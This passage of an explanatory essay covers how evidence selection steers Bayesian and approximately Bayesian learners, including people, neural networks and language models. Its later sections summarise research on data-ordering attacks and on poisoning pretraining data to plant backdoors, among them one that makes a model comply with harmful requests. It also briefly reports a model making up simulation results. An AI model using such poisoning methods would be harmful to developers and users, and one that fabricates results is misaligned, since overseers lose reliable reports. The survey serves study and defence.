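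The order of the evidence doesn't affect the final beliefs of an exact Bayesian who sees the whole record, provided the data are exchangeable, meaning that under each hypothesis the same results are equally probable in any order. The 100 trials with 55 successes and 45 failures leave her at 7.4 to 1 in favour of a 55% success rate over a 45% one, whatever the order. If the chooser shows her all the failures first, the odds against the higher rate rise to 8,350 to 1, but the successes then bring her back to 7.4 to 1 in favour of it, so he gains from this order only if he stops before showing her everything.

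### Stopping at a favourable moment

Suppose the true rate is 45% and the chooser wants the learner to believe it is 55%. He runs trials one at a time, shows her every result, and plans to stop when she is 95% sure of the higher rate. She doesn't need to correct for this plan because his decision to stop depends only on results she has already seen. It therefore adds no evidence about the treatment and cancels out of the likelihood ratio. But he might still hope that if he runs enough trials, a lucky run of results will make her 95% sure.

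An inequality that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939 limits this hope. A learner who starts at 0.5 needs a likelihood ratio of 19 to reach 0.95. Consider every sequence of results that ends at the moment the ratio first reaches 19. No two of them can both happen, because a run of trials can reach 19 for the first time only once. The limit on misleading evidence that applied to the prosecutor therefore covers all of them together:

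chance of ever reaching 0.95 when the hypothesis is false ≤ 1/19, or about 5.3%

The bound doesn't depend on the length of the sequences, so waiting longer doesn't change it. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) proves the same bound in a different way. If the hypothesis is false, the likelihood ratio at stopping averages at most 1 under any stopping rule, so the probability that it is 19 or more is at most 1/19.

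In this example, each success multiplies the learner's odds by 11/9 and each failure undoes one success, so the chooser needs 15 more successes than failures. If the true rate is 45%, his chance of ever getting that far ahead is (9/11)^15, or 4.9%. It would be about 0.6% if he had to commit to exactly 100 trials, so choosing when to stop helps him a lot, but it can't take him past the ceiling. If the true rate is 55%, he is certain to reach that lead eventually. Under the learner's prior, his overall chance of convincing her is therefore 52.5%, compared with 52.6% for the best possible test. With unlimited trials, a chooser who controls only when to stop an ordinary test does almost as well as one who can design any test.

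Ville's inequality applies to the highest ratio reached at any time, as well as the ratio at the end. Suppose the chooser runs ten thousand trials in private, finds the point where the record looked best for the false hypothesis, and shows the learner only the record up to that point. Even if she naively takes this record at face value, he can't get her to 0.95 more than 5.3% of the time. He does much better if he can discard a whole run and start again. If each run has a 4.9% chance of getting her to 0.95, 14 attempts give him an even chance of at least one success. But he must then hide the failed runs, which means he is selecting results and no longer just choosing when to stop.

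*Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) cautions that although the inequality lets a researcher treat the best ratio so far as evidence and still continue, it does not by itself justify switching to a different experiment or a different way of scoring the results.

### Looking at the data too often

A significance tester has no such protection if she uses a threshold meant for a single look. If she tests at the usual 5% level after every batch and stops at the first significant result, she gets many chances to be wrong. *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter, gives error rates that Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 for equally spaced looks. The figure for ten looks comes from Klim McPherson's work, which the James Lind Library describes in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

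| Number of looks at the data | Chance of declaring an effect that isn't there |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14.2% |
| 10 | nearly 20% |
| 100 | 37.4% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% |

With no limit on the number of looks, the tester's chance of a false positive rises to 100%, because her threshold is a fixed number of standard errors and random data will eventually cross any such threshold. A Bayesian who compares "no effect" with a spread of possible effects needs more standard errors as the data accumulate, and this requirement grows slowly but fast enough to hold the error rate down. The tester can fix her method by planning her looks in advance. McPherson calculated that, with ten looks, a threshold of 1.07% at each would keep the overall error rate at 5%.

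Bayesian analyses can have the same problem. In *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026) simulated the experiments that companies use to compare two versions of a product, A and B. The simulated analyst checked the results continuously, with up to 5,000 observations of each version. When the versions were equally good, a significance tester wrongly declared B better 30.3% of the time. So did a Bayesian who started with a flat prior, which spreads belief evenly over all possible differences, and stopped once she was 95% sure that B was better, because the two rules are algebraically the same. She considered only the hypotheses that B is better and that A is better, and gave no probability to the truth that they are equal, so Ville's inequality did not limit her error rate. A Bayesian who compared "no difference" with a range of possible differences,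 and stopped at a likelihood ratio of 20, made the mistake only 1.6% to 1.9% of the time. This rate is well below 5% partly because Schultzberg and Frånberg counted only errors in B's favour.

### Reasoning to a foregone conclusion

In *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion*, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1996) asked whether an experiment could be certain to raise a Bayesian's belief in a hypothesis. With ordinary probabilities it cannot, because the possible posteriors must average to the prior, which is impossible if they are all above it.

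They found an exception for learners whose probabilities break countable additivity, the rule that the chance that one of an endless list of mutually exclusive possibilities occurs is the sum of their separate chances. Someone who thinks that a number could be any whole number, all equally likely, breaks the rule, because each number has probability zero but together they have probability 1. Suppose she thinks this about two independent numbers, and considers each equally likely to be the larger. If the chooser shows her the first number and it is 1,000, she will be certain that the second is larger, because only a thousand or so whole numbers are no larger than 1,000, and their total probability is zero. The same would happen with any other first number. If he shows her the second number instead, she will be certain that the first is larger, so his choice of which number to show determines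 her conclusion.

Nobody could draw numbers this way, but flat priors similarly spread belief over an endless range, and statisticians use them often. Even priors without this flaw can give less protection than they seem to. In *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, de Heide and Grünwald (2017) repeat a simulation in which an experimenter stops once the odds reach 10 to 1 either way, or after 25 observations. Among the runs that ended at any given odds, the hypotheses were true about as often as the odds implied. But the simulation drew the true effects from the learner's own prior. Statisticians often choose a default prior for convenience, and de Heide and Grünwald show that the odds may then be misleading for particular values of the quantity under study. For instance, suppose A is better than B by a tiny amount. A learner's chance of becoming 95% sure that B is better may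 be at most 1/19 when averaged over all the advantages she thinks A might have, but it will be much higher when the advantage is this small. A chooser who knows the true value could pick the questions on which she is most likely to be misled.

*Safe Testing* (2019) identifies another exception. Some default priors, including one for comparing two proportions, depend on how many observations the researcher plans to collect. If she stops early, neither the prior for the planned number nor the prior for the actual number is correct.

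### When order matters to a Bayesian

If the learner has time to read only ten of the 100 trial reports, whoever orders them also selects which ones she reads, and so can steer what she concludes. If the first ten were all failures and she took them for a random sample, she would end up at 7.4 to 1 against the higher rate, even though the full record favours that rate by the same odds. If she knew that failures always came first, she would learn only that the record contained at least ten of them, which is almost certain at either rate.

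Order can also be evidence. Fifty successes followed by fifty failures suggest that a treatment has stopped working, perhaps because a bacterium has become resistant, while the same results in alternation do not. When order matters in this way, the data are not exchangeable, and someone who rearranges them without saying so destroys information or creates a false trend. If a well-informed adviser lists the options from best to worst, the learner can also learn from each option's position.

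### Learning one batch at a time

What a neural network, such as a language model, learns depends on the order of its training data, even when it sees all of the data. A network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A loss function measures how badly the network does on an example, and the gradient of the loss gives the direction of change in the weights that increases the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent takes a small batch of examples, computes their average gradient, moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction, and repeats this with the next batch. The learning rate sets how far the weights move. One pass through all the data is an epoch, and training usually shuffles the data so that each batch roughly represents the whole.

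A batch's gradient depends on the current weights, which earlier batches have already moved. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0. Example A moves it a tenth of the way towards 1, and example B moves it a tenth of the way towards −1. If A comes first, the weight goes to 0.1 and then to −0.01. If B comes first, it goes to −0.1 and then to 0.01. In both cases, the weight ends slightly closer to the later example's target. After another 44 such steps, an example's influence falls to about 1% of what it was.

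Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, write the result of an epoch as a series in the learning rate, η:

final weights ≈ starting weights − η × (sum of the batches' gradients) + η² × (sum, over every pair of batches, of the later one's curvature × the earlier one's gradient)

Here the curvature is the rate at which a batch's gradient changes as the weights move, and all quantities are measured at the starting weights. Only the second sum depends on which batch in each pair came first, so it is the only one that an attacker who controls just the order can manipulate. In the one-weight example, the first sum is zero and the second is 0.01 in size, which accounts for the whole result. Each pair adds little to the second sum when the learning rate is low, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of batches, so the total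 can be large.

### Damaging a model with clean data

Shumailov and colleagues were the first to show that reordering clean data can damage or steer a model. Their attacker sits in the system that supplies the data, and can't see the model or change any example. During the first epoch he lets the data through and trains a smaller model on it. From then on he arranges the data according to the smaller model's losses. They tried four such arrangements on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. The table gives accuracy on new examples, with the range across the four arrangements.

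| What the attacker reorders | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Whole batches | 78.2–79.7% | 51.5–54.0% | 90.4–91.8% |
| Individual examples | 26.1–31.0% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.5–89.2% |

The bottom row understates the damage to the photograph models because each figure comes from the model's best epoch, which for these models was the first, before the attacker had started reordering. In almost all later epochs, these models did no better than random guessing. In one test, the attacker reordered only the tenth epoch, and accuracy was still about 3% lower at the hundredth.

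Sorting individual examples is so destructive because the batches stop resembling the whole data set. In the most harmful single-epoch attack, every batch contained examples of only one class. Reordering whole batches leaves their contents mixed, and a further test by Shumailov and colleagues suggests that order alone did little of the harm in the middle row, where the attacker kept reusing the batches from the first epoch. When the training program drew fresh batches every epoch and the attacker could only reorder them, accuracy never fell by more than 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 or 3.2 on CIFAR-100. Even with fresh batches, an attacker who could sort individual examples cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 55 to 66 points with one of the arrangements.

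Shumailov and colleagues also planted a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger, by training a model on unaltered photographs whose combined gradient resembled that of photographs containing the trigger. An attacker who could see the model got it to give the answer he wanted for 91% of images with a flag-like trigger, compared with about 11% without the attack and over 99% with altered training images. An attacker who couldn't see the model managed between 49% and 68%, depending on the batch size. With a less conspicuous trigger of nine white lines, even the attacker who could see the model reached only 34%. The attacker had to choose which photographs went into a batch, repeating some and leaving others out, so the result is better evidence of the power of selecting clean data than of ordering it.

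Later work supports the finding that order can do damage, but suggests limits on how precisely it can steer a learner. *Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022) derives how fast some related training methods converge when an adversary picks every shuffle, and concludes that the theory explains why such attacks lower accuracy and lengthen training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) considers an attacker who has the training data and wants to reorder it so that training ends at the exact weights of somebody else's model. Its analysis suggests that reordering is unlikely to achieve this, which is plausible because the attacker cannot change the largest term in the series.

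An attacker who controls only the start of training seems to achieve little. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) chose 100 of the 60,000 handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard data set, and put them first, in an order designed to push part of a small network towards inactivity. After five epochs, accuracy was 95.04%, compared with 95.93% for normal training. Li and colleagues call the effect modest, but even that may overstate it, because they ran each version only once. Placing 20 digits first did more harm than placing 50, which suggests that chance accounts for some of the differences. They let the rest of the training proceed normally, whereas Shumailov's attacker kept control of the order after the first epoch.

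### Traces of order in language models

The order of training leaves a trace in language models even when nobody has tampered with it. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this trace to test whether one model is a modified copy of another. They examined more than 40 models that developers had made by further training Pythia and OLMo models, and checked whether each gave higher probability to text that came later in its parent's training. The parent models have between 1 and 12 billion weights and a public record of their training order. In all but six cases, the correlation between probability and training order was so strong that chance would produce it at most about once in 100 million tries. The effect on any single text is faint, so the test combines many texts.

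Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, found a clearer trace in a more artificial setting. They trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, in six stages on facts about 16,000 people, using made-up names so that the model would have no prior information about them. A simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could tell names from the first stage from names in the last with about 90% accuracy, including names that weren't in the classifier's own training data. After 30 more epochs on all the facts mixed together, its accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. They found the same pattern in Qwen2.5 models. When they mixed the facts from the beginning, though, the classifier did no better than chance.

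Both studies show that models retain information about order, but neither shows that whoever chooses the order could use this to change what a model believes. There is more direct evidence that order changes answers when the material is in a prompt. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models a series of measurements and a written summary that pointed to opposite conclusions, and asked whether a risk would be high or low. The models came from the Qwen3, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families and had between 1.7 and 14 billion weights. Exactly one source was right each time, and the experimenters controlled which came first. Nearly all the models were more accurate when the correct source came last, even though the order did not indicate which source was correct.

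The effect was largest when the wrong source was a forecast from an outside tool. The models almost always answered correctly from the measurements or summary alone. When a false forecast followed, the accuracy of the Qwen3 and Gemma models often fell to near zero, even though the prompt stated that the tool had used the same observations. Putting the forecast first improved accuracy substantially. Llama and Mistral were much less affected by the forecasts, and larger Qwen3 models were not consistently less affected than smaller ones. Carletti and colleagues used invented data and fairly small models, so the size of the effect may differ with real data or larger models.

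### Shuffles that the chooser cannot set

A user can check whether order matters in a prompt by giving a model the same sources in two different orders and seeing whether the answer changes. In training, the usual protection is to shuffle the data, but this only works if the chooser can't control the shuffle. Computers shuffle with a pseudorandom generator, which turns a starting number, or seed, into a fixed sequence that looks random. Someone who picks the seed can try many of them and keep the one that gives the order he likes best. If the effects of random orders on the quantity he cares about follow a normal distribution, the best of a thousand seeds will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million about 4.9. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers should be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from.

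*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes a way to keep the trainer from controlling the order of the data when he may be the attacker. A random seed sets both the model's starting weights and the order of the data, and it depends on the data set and a random number that he can't choose. He therefore has to choose his data before he knows what the weights will be when each example arrives, so he can't design examples to push them in a particular direction. If he adds data later, he needs a new seed. Each new data set has to be large enough that he can't get a particular order by making small changes and trying again.

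Random order protects the learner only from attacks that depend on order. In another experiment, Li and colleagues added 200 artificial images, all labelled as the same digit, to the 60,000 genuine ones and let the training program shuffle everything. For most choices of digit, accuracy after five epochs fell to about 86% to 88%, from 96%. That drop was roughly ten times the one they got by arranging 100 genuine images.

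## Learners that only approximately follow Bayes' rule

The limits on how far a chooser can steer a selection-aware learner, such as the 60% ceiling on convictions, assume the learner follows Bayes' rule exactly. People don't, and language models do so only under some conditions. A small departure from the rule weakens the limits slightly at first, but the effect can build up over many rounds of evidence.

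Suppose errors in the learner's updating let the chooser raise her belief by up to d per round on average. If she starts at p, her average belief after T rounds is at most p + Td. Putting this in place of p in the p/q ceiling gives

chance of reaching q within T rounds ≤ (p + Td)/q

The limit also holds for a chooser who stops as soon as the learner's belief reaches q, because stopping early only gives the drift less time to add up. With a drift of 0.02 per round, the limit on the probability of moving a learner from 0.3 to 0.9 rises from 33% to 56% after ten rounds. After 30 rounds it reaches 100% and no longer rules anything out. A chooser can sometimes reach the limit exactly. For example, if the learner's belief rises to 0.48 over nine rounds, the chooser can use the tenth for a test that moves it to 0.9 with probability 56% and to zero otherwise.

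A wrong prior is one source of drift, as when the judge thought that 30% of defendants were guilty and the true figure was 60%. This drift is limited, because more evidence can't push her average belief past 60%. But if she repeats an error with every new piece of evidence, the resulting drift may have no such limit.

A similar bound holds for false hypotheses, because a Bayesian's odds in favour of one don't rise on average. If errors can inflate the odds by a factor of up to 1 + e per round, the chance of reaching q within T rounds is at most (1 + e)^T times the Bayesian limit. For a learner that starts at 0.3, the Bayesian limit on the chance of reaching 0.9 is 4.8%. Inflation of 5% per round raises the limit to 7.8% after ten rounds and 55% after fifty.

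### Errors that a chooser can plan around

Some errors are regular enough for the chooser to calculate his best strategy almost as before. De Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, show that concavification still works if the learner's belief after any result depends only on her prior and the correct Bayesian belief. They call the function that relates her belief to these two a distortion function. It exists when her response to a result depends only on how probable the result was under one hypothesis relative to another, and not on how the chooser labels it or what other results he might have obtained.

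The chooser then plots, above each correct belief, the payoff he would get from the learner's distorted version of it, and finds the roof over this new graph. If he only wants to get her belief past one threshold, q, he can aim for the correct belief that she would distort into q.

The table applies this to the judge, who starts at 0.3 and convicts at 0.5. Psychologists call the error in the second row conservatism and the error in the last row base-rate neglect.

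| How the judge updates | Correct belief a "guilty" report must justify | Highest conviction rate | Her average belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly by Bayes' rule | 0.50 | 60% | 0.30 |
| Moves three-quarters of the way to the correct belief | 0.57 | 53% | 0.30 |
| Uses the square root of the likelihood ratio | 0.70 | 43% | 0.21 |
| Uses the square root of the prior odds | 0.40 | 76% | 0.38 |

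Errors can therefore help or hinder the prosecutor. De Clippel and Zhang point out that a chooser does worst with a stubborn learner who never updates and best with a gullible one who adopts whatever belief he suggests. They also prove that no two rules with invertible distortion functions can be ranked across all persuasion problems, so a Bayesian is neither always easier nor always harder to persuade than someone with a given error of this type. In one of their examples, a customer may do better on average if she is biased against the product a firm is trying to sell her.

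The last row assumes that the judge updates only once. If she takes the square root of her current odds every time a report arrives, even an empty report raises her probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.40, and two more raise it to 0.47. The prosecutor can then order an investigation that implicates 95% of innocent defendants and get convictions in 96% of cases.

Concavification fails when a learner's response depends on how the evidence is packaged. Suppose the judge treats copies of a report as independent reports, and the laboratory sends ten copies. The prosecutor can then implicate 92% of innocent defendants and convict 94% of all defendants, and with more copies he can convict even more. De Clippel and Zhang cite earlier work proving that a sender can get close to his ideal outcome against a learner who neglects correlation like this. They also describe a learner who reads each section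 of a report separately and averages the resulting beliefs. Her response also depends on the packaging, although her beliefs still equal her prior on average.

### Judges who are nearly rational

A learner may also make small mistakes that follow no pattern. In *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, Chen and Lin (2023) consider a learner who may take any action whose expected payoff is close to the best available. Suppose the judge accepts any verdict whose chance of being correct is within 0.1 of the best. The prosecutor can be sure of a conviction only if her belief in guilt is above 0.55, so he can guarantee a conviction rate of almost 55%. If she settles every near-tie in his favour, she convicts at 0.45, and the rate rises to 67%. A judge who chooses the best verdict for a belief that is off by up to 0.05 stays within this range.

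Chen and Lin prove that, in general, a learner's small mistakes raise or lower the sender's best payoff only slightly, as long as each of her actions is better than all the others in some state of the world. Without that condition, a sender can lose his entire payoff. In their example, the learner's first action always earns her 0, while her second earns her 1 in one state and 0 in the other. The sender gets 1 only if she takes the first action in the state where both actions earn her 0. If she breaks ties in his favour, he reveals the state and averages 0.5. But she does equally well by always taking the second action, and then he gets 0.

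### Learning from repeated dealings

A learner who deals with the same chooser many times may learn from experience which response to each signal works best, without calculating probabilities. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) studies how far the chooser, here the sender of the signals, can exploit such a learner. In each round, her learning algorithm determines how she will respond to each signal before the sender decides what to send. He may know her algorithm, and he makes no promises about what his signals mean.

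The results depend on two measures of how well the learner does, regret and swap regret. Her regret is how much more she would have earned over all the rounds by following the best fixed rule, which assigns one action to each signal. Her swap regret is how much more she would have earned if, every time she took a given action after a given signal, she had instead taken the best single replacement for that pair. These replacements can reproduce any fixed rule, so low swap regret guarantees low regret and is harder to achieve.

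Lin and Chen compare the sender's average payoff with the classic value, which is the most he could get from a perfect Bayesian by committing to a test. For the prosecutor this is 60%. Over T rounds, and under mild conditions,

most the sender can guarantee ≥ classic value − constant × √(regret/T)

most the sender can get ≤ classic value + constant × (swap regret/T)

The sender can achieve the first bound by using the same signals throughout. The second holds even if he changes them from round to round.

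If the judge's regret and swap regret are both one correct verdict per 100 cases, the prosecutor can guarantee 45.5% convictions and can get at most 61%. The range extends much further below 60% than above it because, when the judge is close to indifferent, wrongly acquitting loses her almost nothing but loses him a whole conviction. He can limit this loss by ordering a stricter investigation, which raises her belief in guilt after a "guilty" report to 0.574. She then gets that report in 52.3% of cases, and each acquittal after one lowers her expected number of correct verdicts by 0.148, so she can make at most 6.8 such acquittals per 100 cases. In the other direction, every conviction beyond 60% is of an innocent defendant and loses her a full correct verdict, so he can gain only one more per 100 cases.

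With standard algorithms, regret and swap regret grow roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so the average per round shrinks towards zero. If the judge keeps her swap regret low, the prosecutor's conviction rate eventually approaches 60%, even if he has no commitment power and she has no prior.

The upper bound can fail if the learner has low regret but not low swap regret. Many popular algorithms are mean-based, meaning they nearly always choose the action with the best total payoff so far for the signal they receive. Lin and Chen give an example with two equally likely states, A and B, and three actions. Each cell shows the sender's payoff and then the learner's, where 0.1 represents a small positive number.

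| State | Action L | Action M | Action R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| B | 0, −1 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

Against a Bayesian learner, the sender's average payoff can't exceed zero. Action R gives him a positive average payoff only if B is more likely than A, but in that case the learner takes M, which never gives him a positive payoff.

Now suppose he faces a mean-based learner for 1,000 rounds. For the first 500, he sends signal 1 whenever the state is A and signal 2 whenever it is B. She learns to answer signal 1 with L, which earns a total payoff of 25 over about 250 rounds, while M would have earned −250. The sender earns nothing in this half. In the second half, he sends signal 1 whenever the state is B and a new signal, 3, whenever it is A. After about 25 more rounds with signal 1, L's total falls to zero. M would now earn her 1 each time, but its total is still far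 below zero because of the first half. She therefore chooses R, whose total is zero, for the remaining 225 rounds with signal 1. The sender earns 2 in each of them, or 450 in all. He loses almost nothing in the rounds with signal 3, because she soon learns to answer it with L.

He averages 0.45 per round instead of zero, and this approaches 0.5 as the small payoff shrinks. He needs the third signal to achieve this with the payoffs Lin and Chen print. They reach the same figure without it by reusing signal 2 for state A, but with those payoffs she would keep answering signal 2 with M, and he would lose 2 each time, wiping out his gain.

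The learner has almost no regret, because no single response to signal 1 would have earned her more than zero over the 1,000 rounds. But she would have earned 225 more if she had played M every time she played R. She mistakenly gives old experience with a signal full weight after its meaning has changed, so the sender can build her trust in a signal and then exploit it.

Lin and Chen note that in some related games, a sender can still do much better than the classic value against a learner with low swap regret if the learner has private information.

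### Testing whether language models drift

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether language models follow the rule that a Bayesian's future beliefs must average to her current one. They showed models 50 flips of a biased coin and had them generate more. Flips that a model invents contain no new information, so on average its forecasts for later flips should match its forecast for the first one. The models were Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4, all of which are now old. Most passed when they generated 25 flips, though GPT-4 often failed, and failures were more common with 100 flips. In a similar test with normally distributed numbers, the forecasts of every model except GPT-3.5 drifted clearly.

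Long sequences give errors more chances to accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it will probably go wrong at least once within 100 steps, as Falck and colleagues reason in general terms.

*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, on a more ordinary task, answering the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while seeing their earlier answers. In the paper's main example, the answer probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the sequence with answers the model had given independently and further training to make early predictions match later ones each reduced the drift.

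A learner's belief can settle and still be wrong. On a test of common sense, Llama answered 78% of questions correctly when asked once, but only 50% when Kim and colleagues took its answer from a long repeated sequence. When the sequence began with five independent answers, accuracy returned to 78%.

### What predicts entrenchment

He and colleagues, who could predict models' revisions from their starting beliefs, measured this with a regression:

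change in belief = constant + M × starting belief

The slope, M, is the Martingale Score, and for a Bayesian it should be zero. A positive score means that models tend to become surer of whatever they already favoured, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, if one model's initial belief is 0.2 higher than another's, the gap grows by an average of 0.02 at each step of reasoning.

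The models tested were GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two Llama 4 models. They forecast events, considered contentious opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper. They either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. Some received no special instructions, while others were told to think critically or to argue only for their existing view. GPT-4o read the reasoning and estimated the belief at each step. Its estimates correlated at 0.72 and 0.88 with those of two human raters, who each judged about 20 problems.

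With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt had positive entrenchment scores. Scores averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. Debate reduced entrenchment overall. In debates about forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 scores were negative, and none differed significantly from zero. DeepSeek R1, which its developers trained to reason at length, was noticeably less entrenched than the other models. Prompting models to argue for an existing view increased entrenchment, but prompting them to think critically made little difference compared with no prompt.

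More entrenched models also forecast less accurately. According to the fitted line for forecasting with step-by-step reasoning, a model with a score of zero would do slightly better than always answering 50%, and a model with a score of 0.04 would do worse. He et al. did not find this link for paper decisions, possibly because acceptance is a noisy measure of the right answer.

### Models that can reason and run code

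Newer results are much better when a model has time to reason about a well-defined problem. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six experiments, using made-up names so that models couldn't rely on what they already knew. They gave each model the prior, the probabilities governing the results and the results so far, then asked it to state the probability of each class and choose the next experiment. They tested five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6.

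Without reasoning, the models' beliefs soon diverged from the correct ones. By the end, they gave the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the three models that supported it were almost exactly right, and the larger Gemma model matched the Bayesian throughout. Reasoning also helped in twenty questions, where the models had to supply their own probabilities. The same Gemma model stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

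Filbry and colleagues also built a version that no formula could solve. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation, but it had no way to run one and sometimes made up the results. Once it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct beliefs.

Models can still contradict themselves between conversations. Filbry and colleagues asked for probabilities of related events, such as a film's rating passing various levels, and checked whether a bookmaker could use the answers to guarantee a profit. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the bookmaker could do so in more than half of cases for almost every model and type of inconsistency. Within one conversation, the bookmaker could do so in only 3 of the 30 cases for Gemini and 1 for Gemma.

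Good updating may not last through a long interaction either. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared models' changes in belief during strategic games with the correct ones. The models' updates were roughly Bayesian in early rounds but got worse as the games continued. At first, the beliefs researchers read from the models' internal activity were much closer to Bayesian than their stated beliefs.

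### What a failed test means for steering

The p/q ceiling is not guaranteed to hold for a learner who fails a martingale test, but she may still be hard to steer, because the direction in which her average belief drifts matters as much as the size of the drift. In the table of judges, the one who takes the square root of the likelihood ratio fails the test because her average belief falls from 0.30 to 0.21. The prosecutor gets only 43% of defendants convicted before her, compared with 60% before a Bayesian.

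Entrenchment could work for or against a chooser. Suppose each step of reasoning increases the distance between a model's belief and 0.5 by 10%. Left alone, a model that starts at 0.3 will fall to 0.07 after eight steps. But if the chooser first raises its belief to 0.7, eight steps will take it past 0.9. If the model responds to the chooser's evidence as a Bayesian would, the chooser has up to a 43% chance of raising its belief to 0.7, compared with up to 33% for raising it directly to 0.9. He et al. didn't test this, because their models received no new outside evidence while reasoning.

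If a learner's beliefs average to her prior, the p/q ceiling holds even if she isn't Bayesian, because its proof uses only that fact. But the limit on how often innocent defendants are convicted may not hold. Suppose a judge ignores the evidence and moves her belief in guilt to 0.5 at random 60% of the time, and to zero otherwise. Her beliefs still average to her prior of 0.3, but she convicts 60% of innocent defendants, above the Bayesian limit of 43%.

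Martingale tests also miss the error that matters most when someone else chooses the evidence, which is ignoring how it was chosen. In the tests by Falck, Kim and their colleagues, the models generated their own evidence, and Filbry and colleagues gave theirs every result along with the correct probabilities. A selection-naive Bayesian could pass all of these tests and still become 89% sure her friend is a good tipster after hearing only about his wins. To measure how far a chooser can steer a model, researchers would have to give it evidence from the same pool with and without the chooser's selection and compare its final beliefs, much as Enke did with people.

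## 250 poisoned documents in a language model's training data

Researchers can measure how far a chooser can steer a language model by training it with and without his material. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this for injection, in which the chooser writes the new items himself. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, they planted documents in the data for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, most of it from the web. About 250 documents had much the same effect on a model with 13 billion parameters, or weights, as on one with 600 million, although the larger model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

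The documents implanted a backdoor that made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. They ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

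The researchers judged the attack by perplexity, which measures how unpredictable text is. If every token were a random pick from 200 equally likely ones, the perplexity would be 200. The attack counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, enough to make the text noticeably worse. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

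Souly and colleagues got similar results with a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They found the same in fine-tuning, the shorter training on selected examples that follows pretraining. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to switch language more than 80% of the time, whether the whole set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. They also planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that made it comply with harmful requests, and a hundredfold increase in clean data again made little difference.

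The number of poisoned examples needed depends on how the developer trains the model. When Souly and colleagues raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate 16-fold, the number fell from 90 to 20. It rose when they put more poisoned examples in each of Pythia's batches, perhaps because a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one behaviour and one way of training. The more general finding is that the number needed hardly changed with the amount of clean data.

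### Why the number can matter more than the share

A rare trigger meets no contrary evidence. Suppose a Bayesian learner wants to know how often gibberish follows a certain phrase, and her prior is equivalent to having seen 1 case of yes and 99 of no. After y further cases of yes and n of no,

probability of gibberish after the phrase = (1 + y) / (100 + y + n)

If 250 planted documents contain the phrase and no others do, she ends up at 251/350, or 72%. Clean documents without the phrase add nothing to either count, so the result is the same whether there are a million of them or a billion. But if 10,000 clean documents contain the phrase and continue normally, she ends up at 251/10,350, or 2.4%. The chooser would then need about 10,100 planted documents to get her to 50%, and more if there were more clean documents with the phrase. This is why the result for rare triggers may not apply to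 beliefs on widely discussed subjects.

The share also matters when the poison damages a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly

damage ≈ C × (share of data poisoned)^a

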